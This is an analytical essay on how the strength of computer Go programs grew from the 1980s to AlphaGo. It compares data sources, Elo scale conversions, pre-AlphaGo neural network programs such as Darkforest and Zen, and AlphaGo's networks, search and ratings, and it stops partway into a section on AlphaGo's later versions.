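Between 1983 and 2014, the best Go programs improved from about 20 kyu to 6 dan on KGS, a gain of 25 ranks in 31 years, or an average of 0.8 ranks a year. They gained about one rank a year until 1997, almost none from then until 2006, and about two ranks a year from 2006 to early 2012. How unusual AlphaGo looks depends on which of these rates one would have expected to continue, and all of them come from patchy data.

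### One stone a year

Grace combined five sets of data and found an average improvement of one stone a year. One set comes from David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, and two draw on Sensei's Library, an online encyclopedia written by Go players.

| Data | Period | What Grace plotted | Rate she found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ing challenges | about 1990–2000 | handicaps at which the yearly champion won or lost | a bit under one stone a year |
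| Estimates by Fotland and Sensei's Library | early 1980s onwards | informed guesses at the best program's rank | no separate rate |
| KGS tournaments for programs | 2005–2013 | each entrant's KGS rank at the time | no separate rate |
| Zen's KGS account | 2009–2013 | average rank in months with tournament games | close to one dan a year |
| Sensei's Library list of KGS ranks | 2007–2012 | when a program first held a rank for 20 rated games in a row | about one stone a year |

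The last three rows all come from KGS and partly describe the same programs, so the agreement between these rates is less impressive than it looks. Grace thought the Sensei's Library list probably used the same server data as her figures, and she treated it as a check on her method. Many programs entered the tournaments without a KGS rank, so they are missing from the data.

The Ing challenges are independent of KGS, but they measure progress in steps of two stones. The record went from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it did not change for three years. Programs gained six stones in the six years from the first prize in 1991 to the last in 1997. Counting the three failed attempts that followed, the gain took nine years, or 0.7 stones a year. Grace could not readily find out what hardware the programs had used or how much time they had.

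Strength estimates for the 1980s are little more than guesses. Fotland himself warned that the estimates from before KGS were poor, because programs seldom entered tournaments with people and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) repeats this warning but still uses the estimates to conclude that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The starting point has a fairly large effect on the average rate of improvement. The average up to 2014 falls to 0.65 ranks a year if the best program of 1983 was really 15 kyu, and rises to almost one if it was 25 kyu.

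### What one handicap game can show

Nick Wedd was more cautious in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He graphed each game as a loose limit on how strong or weak the program could have been, and did not fit a line or calculate a yearly rate.

For example, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, in March 2012 with a four-stone handicap. Wedd's scale counts Takemiya as an amateur 9 dan and four stones as 3½ ranks, so a 5½ dan program would have had an even chance of winning. Wedd allows a margin of one rank and shades everything below 4½ dan in black, because Zen was probably not that weak.

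In June, Zen received a four-stone handicap against Joanne Missingham, a 6 dan professional who counts as an amateur 8 dan, and lost. A program of 4½ dan would have had an even chance of winning. Zen was probably no stronger than 5½ dan, so Wedd shades everything above that in white. The two games together suggest a strength between 4½ and 5½ dan. The shading is partly transparent, so several similar results close together produce a denser band.

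Wedd calls the shaded strengths only "slightly improbable", and the Elo formula supports his caution. A program one rank below the break-even point still wins 21% of its games at dan level and 30% at the weaker kyu level. Two wins at the same handicap are stronger evidence, because such a program would win both games only 4% of the time at dan level and 9% at kyu level.

Wedd left out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more. These include Martin Müller's win after giving 29 stones and Jean-loup Gailly's after giving 20, two of the worst results for the programs of the 1990s. The graph therefore makes those programs look somewhat stronger than the full record would, and the later improvement somewhat smaller.

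Someone who plays the same program persistently can improve by nine stones or more against it, according to computer-go.info. If Handtalk's 1997 level of 6 kyu was nine ranks too generous for this reason, programs gained 20 ranks between 1997 and March 2012, not 11, and the yearly rate was 1.4 ranks instead of 0.8. That correction is probably too large, because the best knowledge-based programs also held about 6 kyu on KGS, where people could play them repeatedly.

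The graph also has a gap between November 2000 and March 2008, when the list contains only three full-board games between people and programs. The programs won all three, with handicaps of 9 or 15 stones. Wins set only a minimum for a program's strength, so these games can't show whether the rapid rise began with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 or a few years earlier. That has to be judged from KGS ranks.

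### Why 84 Elo points a year is almost the same answer

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. At the usual 230 points per rank, one stone a year would be nearly three times as fast, though the two estimates share much of their data. Thompson and colleagues used Wedd's list of games as a key source and added books, papers, tournament reports and information from developers and players. They inferred a program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, much as Wedd did.

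Most of the disagreement comes from using different units. Thompson and colleagues converted ranks to ratings using the European scale, on which each amateur rank is worth 100 points. A gain of 84 points a year is 0.84 ranks a year, and Grace's one stone a year would be 100 points.

A gap of 100 European points implies a different chance of winning at each level, unlike a gap of 100 ordinary Elo points. The EGF published these chances for the formula it used until 2021. The last two columns show them converted to Elo points with the ordinary Elo formula.

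| Player's rank | Chance of beating someone one rank stronger | Ordinary Elo per rank | 0.84 ranks a year in ordinary Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | 87 | 73 |
| 10 kyu | 33.9% | 116 | 97 |
| 1 kyu | 27.8% | 165 | 139 |
| 6 dan | 20.9% | 232 | 195 |

The climb from 20 kyu to 6 dan is 2,500 points on the European scale but about 3,300 in ordinary Elo. Confusing the two scales can cause large errors when converting a jump in strength into years of progress. Suppose a program at about 6 dan improves by two ranks, or 460 ordinary Elo points. Dividing 460 by 84, the yearly gain in European points, gives 5.5 years. The correct divisor is 195, the yearly gain in ordinary Elo at that level, which gives 2.4 years.

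The choice of data could easily explain the small remaining difference between 0.84 ranks and one rank a year. Thompson and colleagues' data run from the 1970s to well past AlphaGo, while Grace's stop in 2013. Thompson and colleagues also drew a line through all the programs in their data, including some well behind the leaders. Most of Grace's evidence comes from programs at or near the top.

Including AlphaGo's successors makes the line steeper, because they are very strong programs at the end of the series, so it can't explain why the rate is lower than Grace's. It also makes 84 points a year a poor baseline for judging AlphaGo, because the line already includes part of the jump. The top of the series must come from a rating list other than the European one, since Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135. The EGF puts a 9 dan professional at 2940, and its current formula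 takes the logarithm of 3300 minus the rating, so it is undefined at 3300 or above.

A simple check suggests the result would be similar without AlphaGo. A rise from 20 kyu in 1983 to 6 dan in 2014 is 81 European rating points a year.

### Fast games and changing opponents

KGS is the best source from 2005 onwards, but one program could hold several ranks there at once. In August 2010, a forum member reported that Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games, which it did in fast games (yoyoma, 2010, *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*). A second account, running the same program with 30 minutes per player and then 30 seconds a move, was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. One player in the discussion thought the lower rank much more likely to be right, while another put Zen halfway between 3 and 4 dan.

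Fast games favour programs because people need extra time for difficult positions. Another forum member noted that The Many Faces of Go did better against people at 10 seconds a move than with 30 minutes for the whole game. The average time per move was similar, but with 30 minutes a person could play the easy moves quickly and save time for the hard ones.

*Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012) reports that by March 2012 Zen held 6 dan in fast games and 5 dan on an account that played slower games on slower hardware. In 19 months, the fast accounts had gained about three ranks (1.9 a year) and the slow account about four (2.5 a year).

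Ranks near the top of the scale were also based on few games between equals. Zen reached 7 dan in late January 2016, mostly through handicap games against low-dan players, and at first had played only one even game against a 7 dan. Within three days it had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, which made the rank more believable, though someone pointed out that the lack of komi gave Zen a small head start.

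CGOS, the server for programs, avoids the problem of people playing worse in a hurry, but the programs playing on it changed too. In a discussion of why its ratings had drifted, *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita and Coulom, 2021), Yamashita pointed out that successive generations of programs had hardly played each other, so few games connected their ratings. He had seen something similar in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, where professional women mostly play other women. The strongest woman's rating was 1578 when he used all her games, but 1286 when he left out those against women.

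None of these records uses a fixed set of opponents, and people on KGS could get used to the programs, so small year-to-year changes are hard to interpret.

### Did progress slow down after 2012?

Progress on KGS appears to have slowed sharply. The table lists when a program first held each rank steadily. The 2011 date comes from *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), a thread that also mentions that Crazy Stone briefly reached 5 dan before falling back to 4 dan.

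| Rank | Date | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dan | August 2010 | Zen |
| 5 dan | June 2011 | Zen |
| 6 dan | March 2012 | Zen |
| 7 dan | January 2016 | Zen |

Zen went from 3 dan to 6 dan in 19 months, then took 46 months to gain one more rank. In a forum poll in March and April 2012, 22 of 27 voters thought a program would hold 7 dan within two years, and nobody chose the correct answer, three to five years. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) also noted a slowdown in the best KGS ranks, followed by a burst of progress shortly before the AlphaGo announcement.

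The record depends on one program, because every date in the table belongs to Zen. Zen won the KGS championship for programs every year from 2011 to 2017, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*. Its rivals were often few and much weaker. At a 2013 event described in *Ninety-fifth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2013), only five programs registered, the organiser added GNU Go to make up the numbers, and Zen won all 24 of its games. If Zen's author had spent a year or two on other work, the KGS record would have flattened even though faster progress was possible.

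Zen's hardware had also stopped growing. It ran on 8 cores at public events in August 2009, on 26 in 2011 and on 30 in late 2012. When it reached 7 dan in 2016, it was running on a server with 20 or 24 cores, depending on the source. Individual cores became somewhat faster over those years, but Zen no longer got the large boost from extra machines it had before 2012, which may explain some of the slowdown.

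Even so, the other evidence suggests the slowdown was largely real. Crazy Stone, by a different programmer, reached 6 dan two years after Zen and did not reach 7 dan before Zen did. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone three games to one in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015. His European rating had barely changed, from 2537 to 2547, so he is the closest the record has to an opponent of constant strength. The two matches show no sign of progress in a year, although eight games against two different programs could easily miss a gain of half a rank.

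In the handicap games listed on computer-go.info, Zen won five of six against professionals with four stones in 2012, but only one of five in 2015. Zen had probably not become weaker. With so few games, luck may have played a part, and some opponents had gained experience. Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9 dan professional, lost to Zen at four stones in June 2012 and beat it at the same handicap in 2015.

The smallest handicap at which a program had beaten a professional stayed at four stones throughout this period, but this is weaker evidence of stalled progress than it seems. Programs had no chance to improve the record until March 2015, when a professional on the list first gave one only three stones on the full board. Cho Chikun, a 9 dan professional, beat Crazy Stone in that game. Later that year Zen lost at the same handicap to Miori Shimosaka, a 2 dan professional, which suggests that it was not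 yet strong enough to beat professionals in general with three stones.

The Monte Carlo programs of small teams therefore probably improved by at most about a quarter of a rank a year after early 2012. Brundage reports that Zen's step to 7 dan came from adding neural networks, so the rate for Monte Carlo methods alone may have been even lower.

### Which rates are reasonable?

The table converts the rates of improvement for different periods into ordinary Elo. It uses the KGS values of 148 points per rank up to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upwards, and their midpoint, 187, for the ranks in between. The periods that end in October 2015 stop at AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui.

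| Period | Change in best rank | Ranks per year | Elo per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1997 | 20 kyu to 6 kyu | 1.0 | 150 |
| 1997–2006 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2006–March 2012 | 6 kyu to 6 dan | 2.0 | 400 |
| March 2012–January 2016 | 6 dan to 7 dan | 0.26 | 60 |
| 1983–October 2015 | 20 kyu to 6 dan | 0.8 | 130 |
| 2006–October 2015 | 6 kyu to 6 dan | 1.2 | 240 |

A forecast of 400 points a year for 2015 would be hard to defend, since programs had not kept up that pace for more than three years. A forecast of 60 points a year assumes the slowdown would last, although the evidence for it comes mainly from two programs. The average since 1983 depends on a guess about the starting level and includes long periods when programs used methods that their authors later abandoned.

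The average rate of improvement since 2006 is the most defensible estimate of the trend that AlphaGo interrupted. It covers the whole period of Monte Carlo tree search, including both the rapid rise and the slowdown, and equals about one rank a year at dan level. Any rate from 60 to 400 Elo points a year is reasonable, but 130 to 240 is easier to justify than either extreme.

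## What had neural networks achieved in Go before AlphaGo was announced?

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, several other Go programs were already using neural networks. The best of them had just reached 7 dan on KGS, after almost four years in which no program had held more than 6 dan. The networks predicted a strong player's next move, as the patterns in Crazy Stone did, but much better. Some could play at dan level without any search.

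### How a network learns to predict moves

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The Go networks were convolutional, a type that had recently done very well at recognising images. Their input was a stack of 19×19 grids, called planes, each recording one fact about every intersection. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) used eight planes. Three marked the player's own stones, sorted by whether their group had one, two or at least three empty points next to it, and three did the same for the opponent's stones. One marked any point where the rules forbade an immediate recapture, and one marked the edge of the board.

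The first layer passes small filters, which are grids of weights, perhaps 5×5, over these planes. At each intersection, the program multiplies the weights by the values under the filter and adds up the results, so the total is high wherever a certain local shape occurs. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's totals, and each 3×3 layer lets stones one line further away affect the result. In the 12-layer network that DeepMind described in 2014, stones up to 13 lines away can affect a point's score.

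The last layer gives each point i a score z(i), and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

where the sum runs over all points j. Suppose only three moves are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the expert chose the second move, the error is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which raises the score of the expert's move relative to the others. It repeats this for millions of positions.

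The usual test of such a network is its accuracy, which is how often its first choice matches the move the human player made in games it was not trained on.

### Two networks in December 2014

In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small neural network that predicted expert moves with 34.6% accuracy, about the same as Crazy Stone's patterns, but the network could not play at any reasonable level. In December 2014 Clark and Storkey at the University of Edinburgh and a group from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto independently published results from much deeper networks. The second group's paper was *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014).

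| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 81,000 professional games, or 86,000 from KGS | 160,000 from KGS |
| Positions | about 16.5 million in each set | 29.4 million |
| Input planes | 8 | 36 |
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for training | 1 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 41.1% (professional), 44.4% (KGS) | 55.2% |
| Wins against GNU Go | 85–91% | 97% |

Both networks simply played the most probable move. Clark and Storkey's network won 12–14% of its games against Fuego, a free Monte Carlo program that had ten seconds a move. Clark and Storkey took GNU Go to be 6–8 kyu and Fuego 2–3 kyu under these conditions, so they estimated their network at 4–5 kyu. The Elo formula supports this estimate. At kyu level, a win rate of 86% against GNU Go puts the network about two ranks above it, and 13% against Fuego puts the network about two ranks below Fuego.

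The DeepMind network was stronger. It won 47% of games against Pachi, another free program, when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts a move, and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. It also predicted expert moves about as accurately as Aja Huang, a 6 dan player and one of the paper's authors, who guessed 52% of a sample correctly. This did not make the network a 6 dan player, because a player can choose the expert move most of the time and still lose a large group through one mistake. Maddison and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes misjudged whether large groups were alive.

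The two groups disagreed about whether to show the network the previous moves. Players often reply near the last move, so seeing it makes the next one easier to predict. Clark and Storkey left this information out because they feared that the network would learn to play near the last move instead of judging the position. The results give their view some support. Their network predicted 44% of moves correctly and beat GNU Go in 86% of games. A three-layer DeepMind network that saw earlier moves predicted 48% correctly but beat GNU Go in only 62% of games. The networks also differed in depth, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing previous moves.

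Maddison and colleagues also combined their network with Monte Carlo tree search. Running the network is slow compared with playouts, so the program sent new positions to the GPU in batches of 128 and kept searching while it waited about 0.15 seconds for the results. With 100,000 playouts a move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. This is a gain of about 330 Elo points, or perhaps one and a half ranks, although games between two versions of the same program may exaggerate the difference.

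Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and David Silver, who wrote the DeepMind paper, all later co-wrote the paper that announced AlphaGo, but Clark and Storkey did not. The 2014 network, published ten months before the match against Fan Hui, was therefore an early product of the work that led to AlphaGo.

### Darkforest

Other programmers took up the idea quickly. By April 2015 Detlef Schmicker had released his own network to members of the mailing list for Go programmers. In May Yuandong Tian of Facebook started work on Darkforest, with Yan Zhu of Rutgers University. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network with 12 layers, the same number as DeepMind's, but at least twice as many filters in most of them. Tian and Zhu trained their better versions to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that the network would learn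 about plans as well as immediate replies.

The table gives the percentage of games each network won without any search.

| Opponent | Playouts per move | DeepMind, 2014 | First Darkforest | Best Darkforest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | – | 97 | 97 | 99.7 |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47 | 67 | 94 |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11 | 23 | 74 |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23 | 87 | 99 |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 13 | 52 | 91 |

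Darkforest's accuracy was 57%, only about two percentage points higher than the DeepMind network's. Over a wide range, more accurate networks play better. DeepMind's smallest network, with 37.5% accuracy, beat GNU Go in only 3% of games. But small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to strength. Training on two or three future moves raised Darkforest's win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points with hardly any change in accuracy. Darkforest's larger size probably mattered too, since a version with about as many weights as DeepMind's network won only 43% of games against Pachi at 10,000 playouts.

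The first version of Darkforest joined KGS at the end of August 2015 and played about 2,000 unranked games in three months. Tian and Zhu put this version and its successor at 1–2 dan. The first version's win rate fell surprisingly little against stronger players, from 56% against 1 dans to 50% against 2 dans and 47% against 3 dans. At the KGS rate of 226 Elo points per rank, a program that wins half its games against 2 dans should win only 21% against 3 dans. Handicaps could explain this, or, as Tian and Zhu suspected, strong players may not have taken unranked games seriously.

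Later versions of Darkforest held a stable 3 dan without search and 5 dan with it, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), a paper on a Go assistant that uses the program. Brundage counts the rise to 5 dan as an improvement of two to three ranks within a few months. Much of that improvement came from adding the kind of search that Zen and Crazy Stone already used. Zen first held 3 dan in 2010 and 5 dan in 2011, so in less than a year Darkforest reached the level the best program had reached about four and a half years earlier.

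Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's Go program could move in 0.1 seconds and still be as good as systems that had taken years to build, in a post discussed in Bonobo's forum thread *Facebook is developing a Go AI*. This was fair if he meant the Go program Zen as it was in 2010, but not as it was in 2016.

Search helped mainly with local fighting, where the network was weak. The network often lost games because a large group died in a race to capture. With only 1,000 playouts a move, the search version of the first Darkforest beat the network alone in 90% of games. The search version of the best network beat that network alone in 62.5% of games, but adding search lowered its win rate against Pachi from 94% to 80%. With 5,000 playouts, the win rate against Pachi rose to 95.5%. Tian and Zhu tentatively suggest that a short search improved the tactics but interfered with the network's judgement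 of the whole board.

Darkforest entered a KGS tournament for programs on 10 January 2016 and came third of eight, with five wins in seven games. Zen won the event, and DolBaram, a Korean program, was second. According to the organiser's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), Darkforest lost to Zen on time while it was winning. If it had won that game and all other results had stayed the same, it would have finished with six wins to Zen's five. One game is not enough to show that the two programs were equally strong, especially as Zen was at least a rank higher on KGS. Aya and HiraBot also used neural networks but finished fifth and sixth.

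### Zen with a neural network

Zen's programmers started from a much stronger position than Tian and Zhu, because their program was already 6 dan. An experimental version, Zen19X, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because of its neural network. By the end of February it had also beaten Pavol Lisy, a 1 dan professional, in one fast game without komi, according to *Deep Zen Go* (pookpooi, 2016).

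Handicap games soon supported the higher rank. On 7 February Zen beat Atsushi Ida, an 8 dan professional, with four stones. One member in yoyoma's forum thread had expected four stones to be too many, and thought Zen had given up points while staying ahead. On 23 March Zen and Darkforest, the top two programs in that month's UEC Cup, a tournament in Tokyo, each played Kobayashi Koichi, a 9 dan professional, with three stones. Zen won and Darkforest lost. Apart from AlphaGo's wins in even games, Zen's was the first win on computer-go.info's list by a program taking only three stones from a professional on the full board. Kobayashi was in his sixties, so the result probably overstates Zen's strength a little.

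### A higher baseline, but still short of professionals

Zen's step from 6 to 7 dan is worth about 226 Elo points, or roughly one year of progress at the average rate since 2006 (240 points a year). Comparing AlphaGo with the programs of January 2016 instead of those of October 2015 therefore reduces its lead by about a year. But AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October, when Darkforest was at about 1–2 dan in its unranked games and the best public rank was still 6 dan. The October comparison is therefore a fairer measure of the jump, though the January one is more useful as a sign of how far other programmers would soon have got with move prediction alone.

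This progress was only partly independent of DeepMind, since Darkforest built directly on DeepMind's 2014 paper. But Clark and Storkey had the same idea in the same month, with one GPU, and had already suggested combining a network with tree search. Public programs would very probably have started using networks in 2015 or soon afterwards even if DeepMind had published nothing.

None of these programs was reliably at professional level when DeepMind announced AlphaGo. In 2015 Zen won only three of its ten listed even games against amateur 5 and 6 dans. On the scale in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the weakest professionals are 6⅓ dan, and Zen's win against Kobayashi would be a fair result for a 6½ dan program. So Zen may have been close to the bottom of the professional range by March 2016, but that estimate depends on one game. Darkforest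 was clearly weaker, and in August 2016 it lost to Andy Liu, a 1 dan professional, despite a three-stone handicap. Move prediction without search also remained well short of professional play, even after Cazenave reached 4 dan with an improved type of network in *Residual Networks for Computer Go*.

The Zen team estimated that Zen was still 500 Elo points behind AlphaGo, according to a translation that pookpooi posted on 1 March 2016. That is a little over two ranks, and means Zen would win about one game in 19 against AlphaGo. The team hoped to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes. Brundage thought that AlphaGo's smallest version, which used a single GPU, might have been no stronger than the latest Zen.

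Before AlphaGo was announced, no leading public program was known to have a working value network, which judges who is winning instead of proposing moves. Tian reportedly said that Darkforest had only a move-predicting network. One programmer, replying to Huang's announcement of AlphaGo, recalled that Schmicker had tried to train a network on win rates in February 2015. Zen had a value network by late August 2016, when it held 8 dan on KGS, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016).

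## How did AlphaGo work, and what ratings did its versions get?

AlphaGo ran the same kind of tree search as Zen and Crazy Stone, but used a policy network and a value network to guide it. In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. DeepMind gave the version that beat Fan Hui an Elo rating of 3140, more than 1,200 points above Crazy Stone. Two years later, it gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5185. AlphaGo's lead over the older programs was large by any calculation, but its size is uncertain by several hundred points.

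### Learning moves from people, then from self-play

In the *Nature* paper that announced AlphaGo, David Silver, Aja Huang and 18 colleagues describe how DeepMind trained the program's networks. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the moves of KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. It used much the same data as for its 2014 network, and training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

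The version of this network that played in AlphaGo's matches predicted 55.4% of moves correctly, hardly more than the 2014 network's 55.2%. A larger DeepMind network reached 57.0% by averaging its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, but it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. AlphaGo with the larger network won only 5% of its games against AlphaGo with the smaller one, presumably because it searched far fewer positions. For its playouts, AlphaGo used a much cruder predictor that matched small patterns. This predicted only 24% of moves correctly but chose a move in two millionths of a second.

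DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and trained it to win games instead of imitating people. The copy played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program changed the network's weights according to

change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of log p)

where p is the probability the network gave to a move it played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. All its moves in a won game therefore became slightly more likely, and all its moves in a lost game slightly less likely. This punishes good moves in lost games too, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins.

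After a day of this on 50 GPUs, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gain of about 240 Elo points. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts a move. The 2014 network had won only 11%, but Facebook's Darkforest won 74% under similar conditions, so the self-play network was perhaps 120 Elo points better than the best network trained only on human games.

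### A network that judges positions

The value network takes a position and returns a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). DeepMind first tried to train it on positions from the KGS games, each labelled with the winner. The network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions, because each game supplies about 180 positions that differ by one stone at a time and all have the same label. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

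To get around this, DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games and took only one position from each. For each game, the computer picked a move number at random. The network that imitated people played both sides up to that point, and the computer then made one completely random legal move. The network trained by self-play finished the game for both sides. The position just after the random move, together with the eventual winner, became one training example. The network trained on these examples, for a week on 50 GPUs, had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was memorising very little.

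In positions from every stage of human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast playouts. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as 100 playouts by the self-play network and took 15,000 times less computation. The value network was the first method of scoring unfinished Go positions that worked at a high level on the full board.

### How the search used both networks

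For each move in the tree, AlphaGo stored the policy network's probability P, the number of times N that the search had tried the move, and the average result Q of those tries. On each pass through the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N)

where "total tries" counts all the moves from that position and the constant c was 5. This resembles the UCT formula in the older programs, but the bonus for uncertainty is now proportional to the move's probability. The effect is easiest to see in an invented position with 100 tries so far.

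| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 70 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.40 × 10/71 = 0.282 | 0.382 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.00 | 5 × 0.30 × 10/30 = 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.001 × 10/2 = 0.025 | 0.225 |

AlphaGo's search tries B next. Move C has the best average, but from only one try, and the policy network gives C a very low probability. UCT with its constant set to 1 would try C next, because C would get a bonus of 2.15 for having had just one try, against 0.26 for A and 0.40 for B. AlphaGo spent very little time on moves that the policy network rated very unlikely, which is how it handled 200 or more legal moves per turn.

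When the search reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways and mixed the results:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast playout, +1 or −1. DeepMind set λ to 0.5. If the value network returned 0.3 and the playout ended in a loss, the position's score was 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35. AlphaGo then updated the averages along the path and chose its move as the older programs did.

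The search used the original policy network, which imitated people, rather than the stronger self-play copy. Huang and colleagues found that the original worked better there, presumably because human players choose a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on a single best one. The copy mainly generated games for the value network.

AlphaGo also left out several techniques that had helped earlier programs. It had no opening book, dynamic komi or progressive widening, and unlike MoGo, it didn't share results between different parts of the search tree. Sharing results no longer helped once the program had a good policy network.

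### Which parts mattered most?

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts removed, always on a single machine at five seconds a move. In versions that searched without the policy network, a simpler predictor using hand-made patterns replaced it.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
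| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

The version that used only playouts was an ordinary, fairly weak Monte Carlo program. It rated 472 points below Crazy Stone, partly because its playouts contained less hand-written Go knowledge. AlphaGo's lead therefore did not come from a better conventional program underneath the networks.

Adding the policy network raised the rating by 959 points, to 2416, which was 487 points above Crazy Stone. Several other programmers were already building programs that combined move prediction and playouts in this way. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points. So roughly half of single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone came from an idea that was already public, though DeepMind ran it on eight GPUs, and roughly half came from the value network. The split depends on the order, since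 the value network would have added 620 points if DeepMind had added it first.

Without playouts, AlphaGo's rating fell by 713 points, even though the value network evaluated positions more accurately than playouts did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other because the value network approximates the results of strong but slow play, while a playout follows one line of moves to the end and scores it exactly.

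### The tournament against other programs

The other programs in the tournament were the latest versions of Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, each running on the best single-machine hardware it supported. All had at most five seconds a move. AlphaGo lost only one of 495 games, which showed almost nothing about how much stronger it was, so DeepMind also had it play games in which it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

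These handicaps were slightly smaller than usual. AlphaGo's value network was trained with a komi of 7.5 points, so White kept the komi even though Black had extra stones. With this komi, four stones are worth three free moves, compared with three and a half in an ordinary handicap game. A program that wins 77% of games while giving a three-rank handicap is almost four ranks stronger than its opponent, and the result against Zen suggests a gap of about 4.4 ranks.

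The version that played Fan Hui spread its search over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and all its games against other programs.

DeepMind used a program called BayesElo to calculate all the ratings together. The ratings are ordinary Elo points, although the paper prints the Elo formula with e where the standard version has 10. With e, a 230-point lead would mean a 64% win rate, but the paper gives 79%, which matches the standard formula.

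### Fan Hui and the link to human ratings

DeepMind put the ratings on a human scale by anchoring them to Fan Hui's rating of 2908 on the Go Ratings website in late 2015. That list's zero point had evidently moved since July, when Lee Sedol was rated 2590.

Fan and AlphaGo played ten games between 5 and 9 October 2015, two each day. In the five formal games, each side had an hour and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. In the five informal games, they had only the overtime periods. Fan chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation, and won the informal games 3–2.

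DeepMind counted all ten games equally in its ratings. A score of 8–2 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3149, close to BayesElo's figure of 3140. But with so few games, a 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's true win rate runs from 49% to 94%, so it could have been anywhere from about level with Fan to nearly 490 points stronger. The formal games alone would give no upper limit. Every program's position on the human scale has this uncertainty, because these ten games link them all to human players.

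### The match against Lee Sedol

Five months later, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul, from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth, all by resignation.

Lee had expected to win easily, and many professionals agreed after seeing the October games. The program in Seoul was clearly better, and Cho Hanseung, a professional who watched the first game, thought it had improved greatly since it beat Fan. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that most professionals would not have considered. Some of its later moves looked like mistakes because they gave away points, but AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20. A close score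 against AlphaGo is therefore poor evidence that the opponent was nearly as strong.

The 4–1 result shows that AlphaGo was among the best players in the world, but five games are too few to estimate its rating precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 90 points below Lee's rating to 570 points above it.

### AlphaGo Lee, Master and Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program had changed and gives ratings for four versions. It calls the October 2015 program AlphaGo Fan and the March 2016 program AlphaGo Lee.

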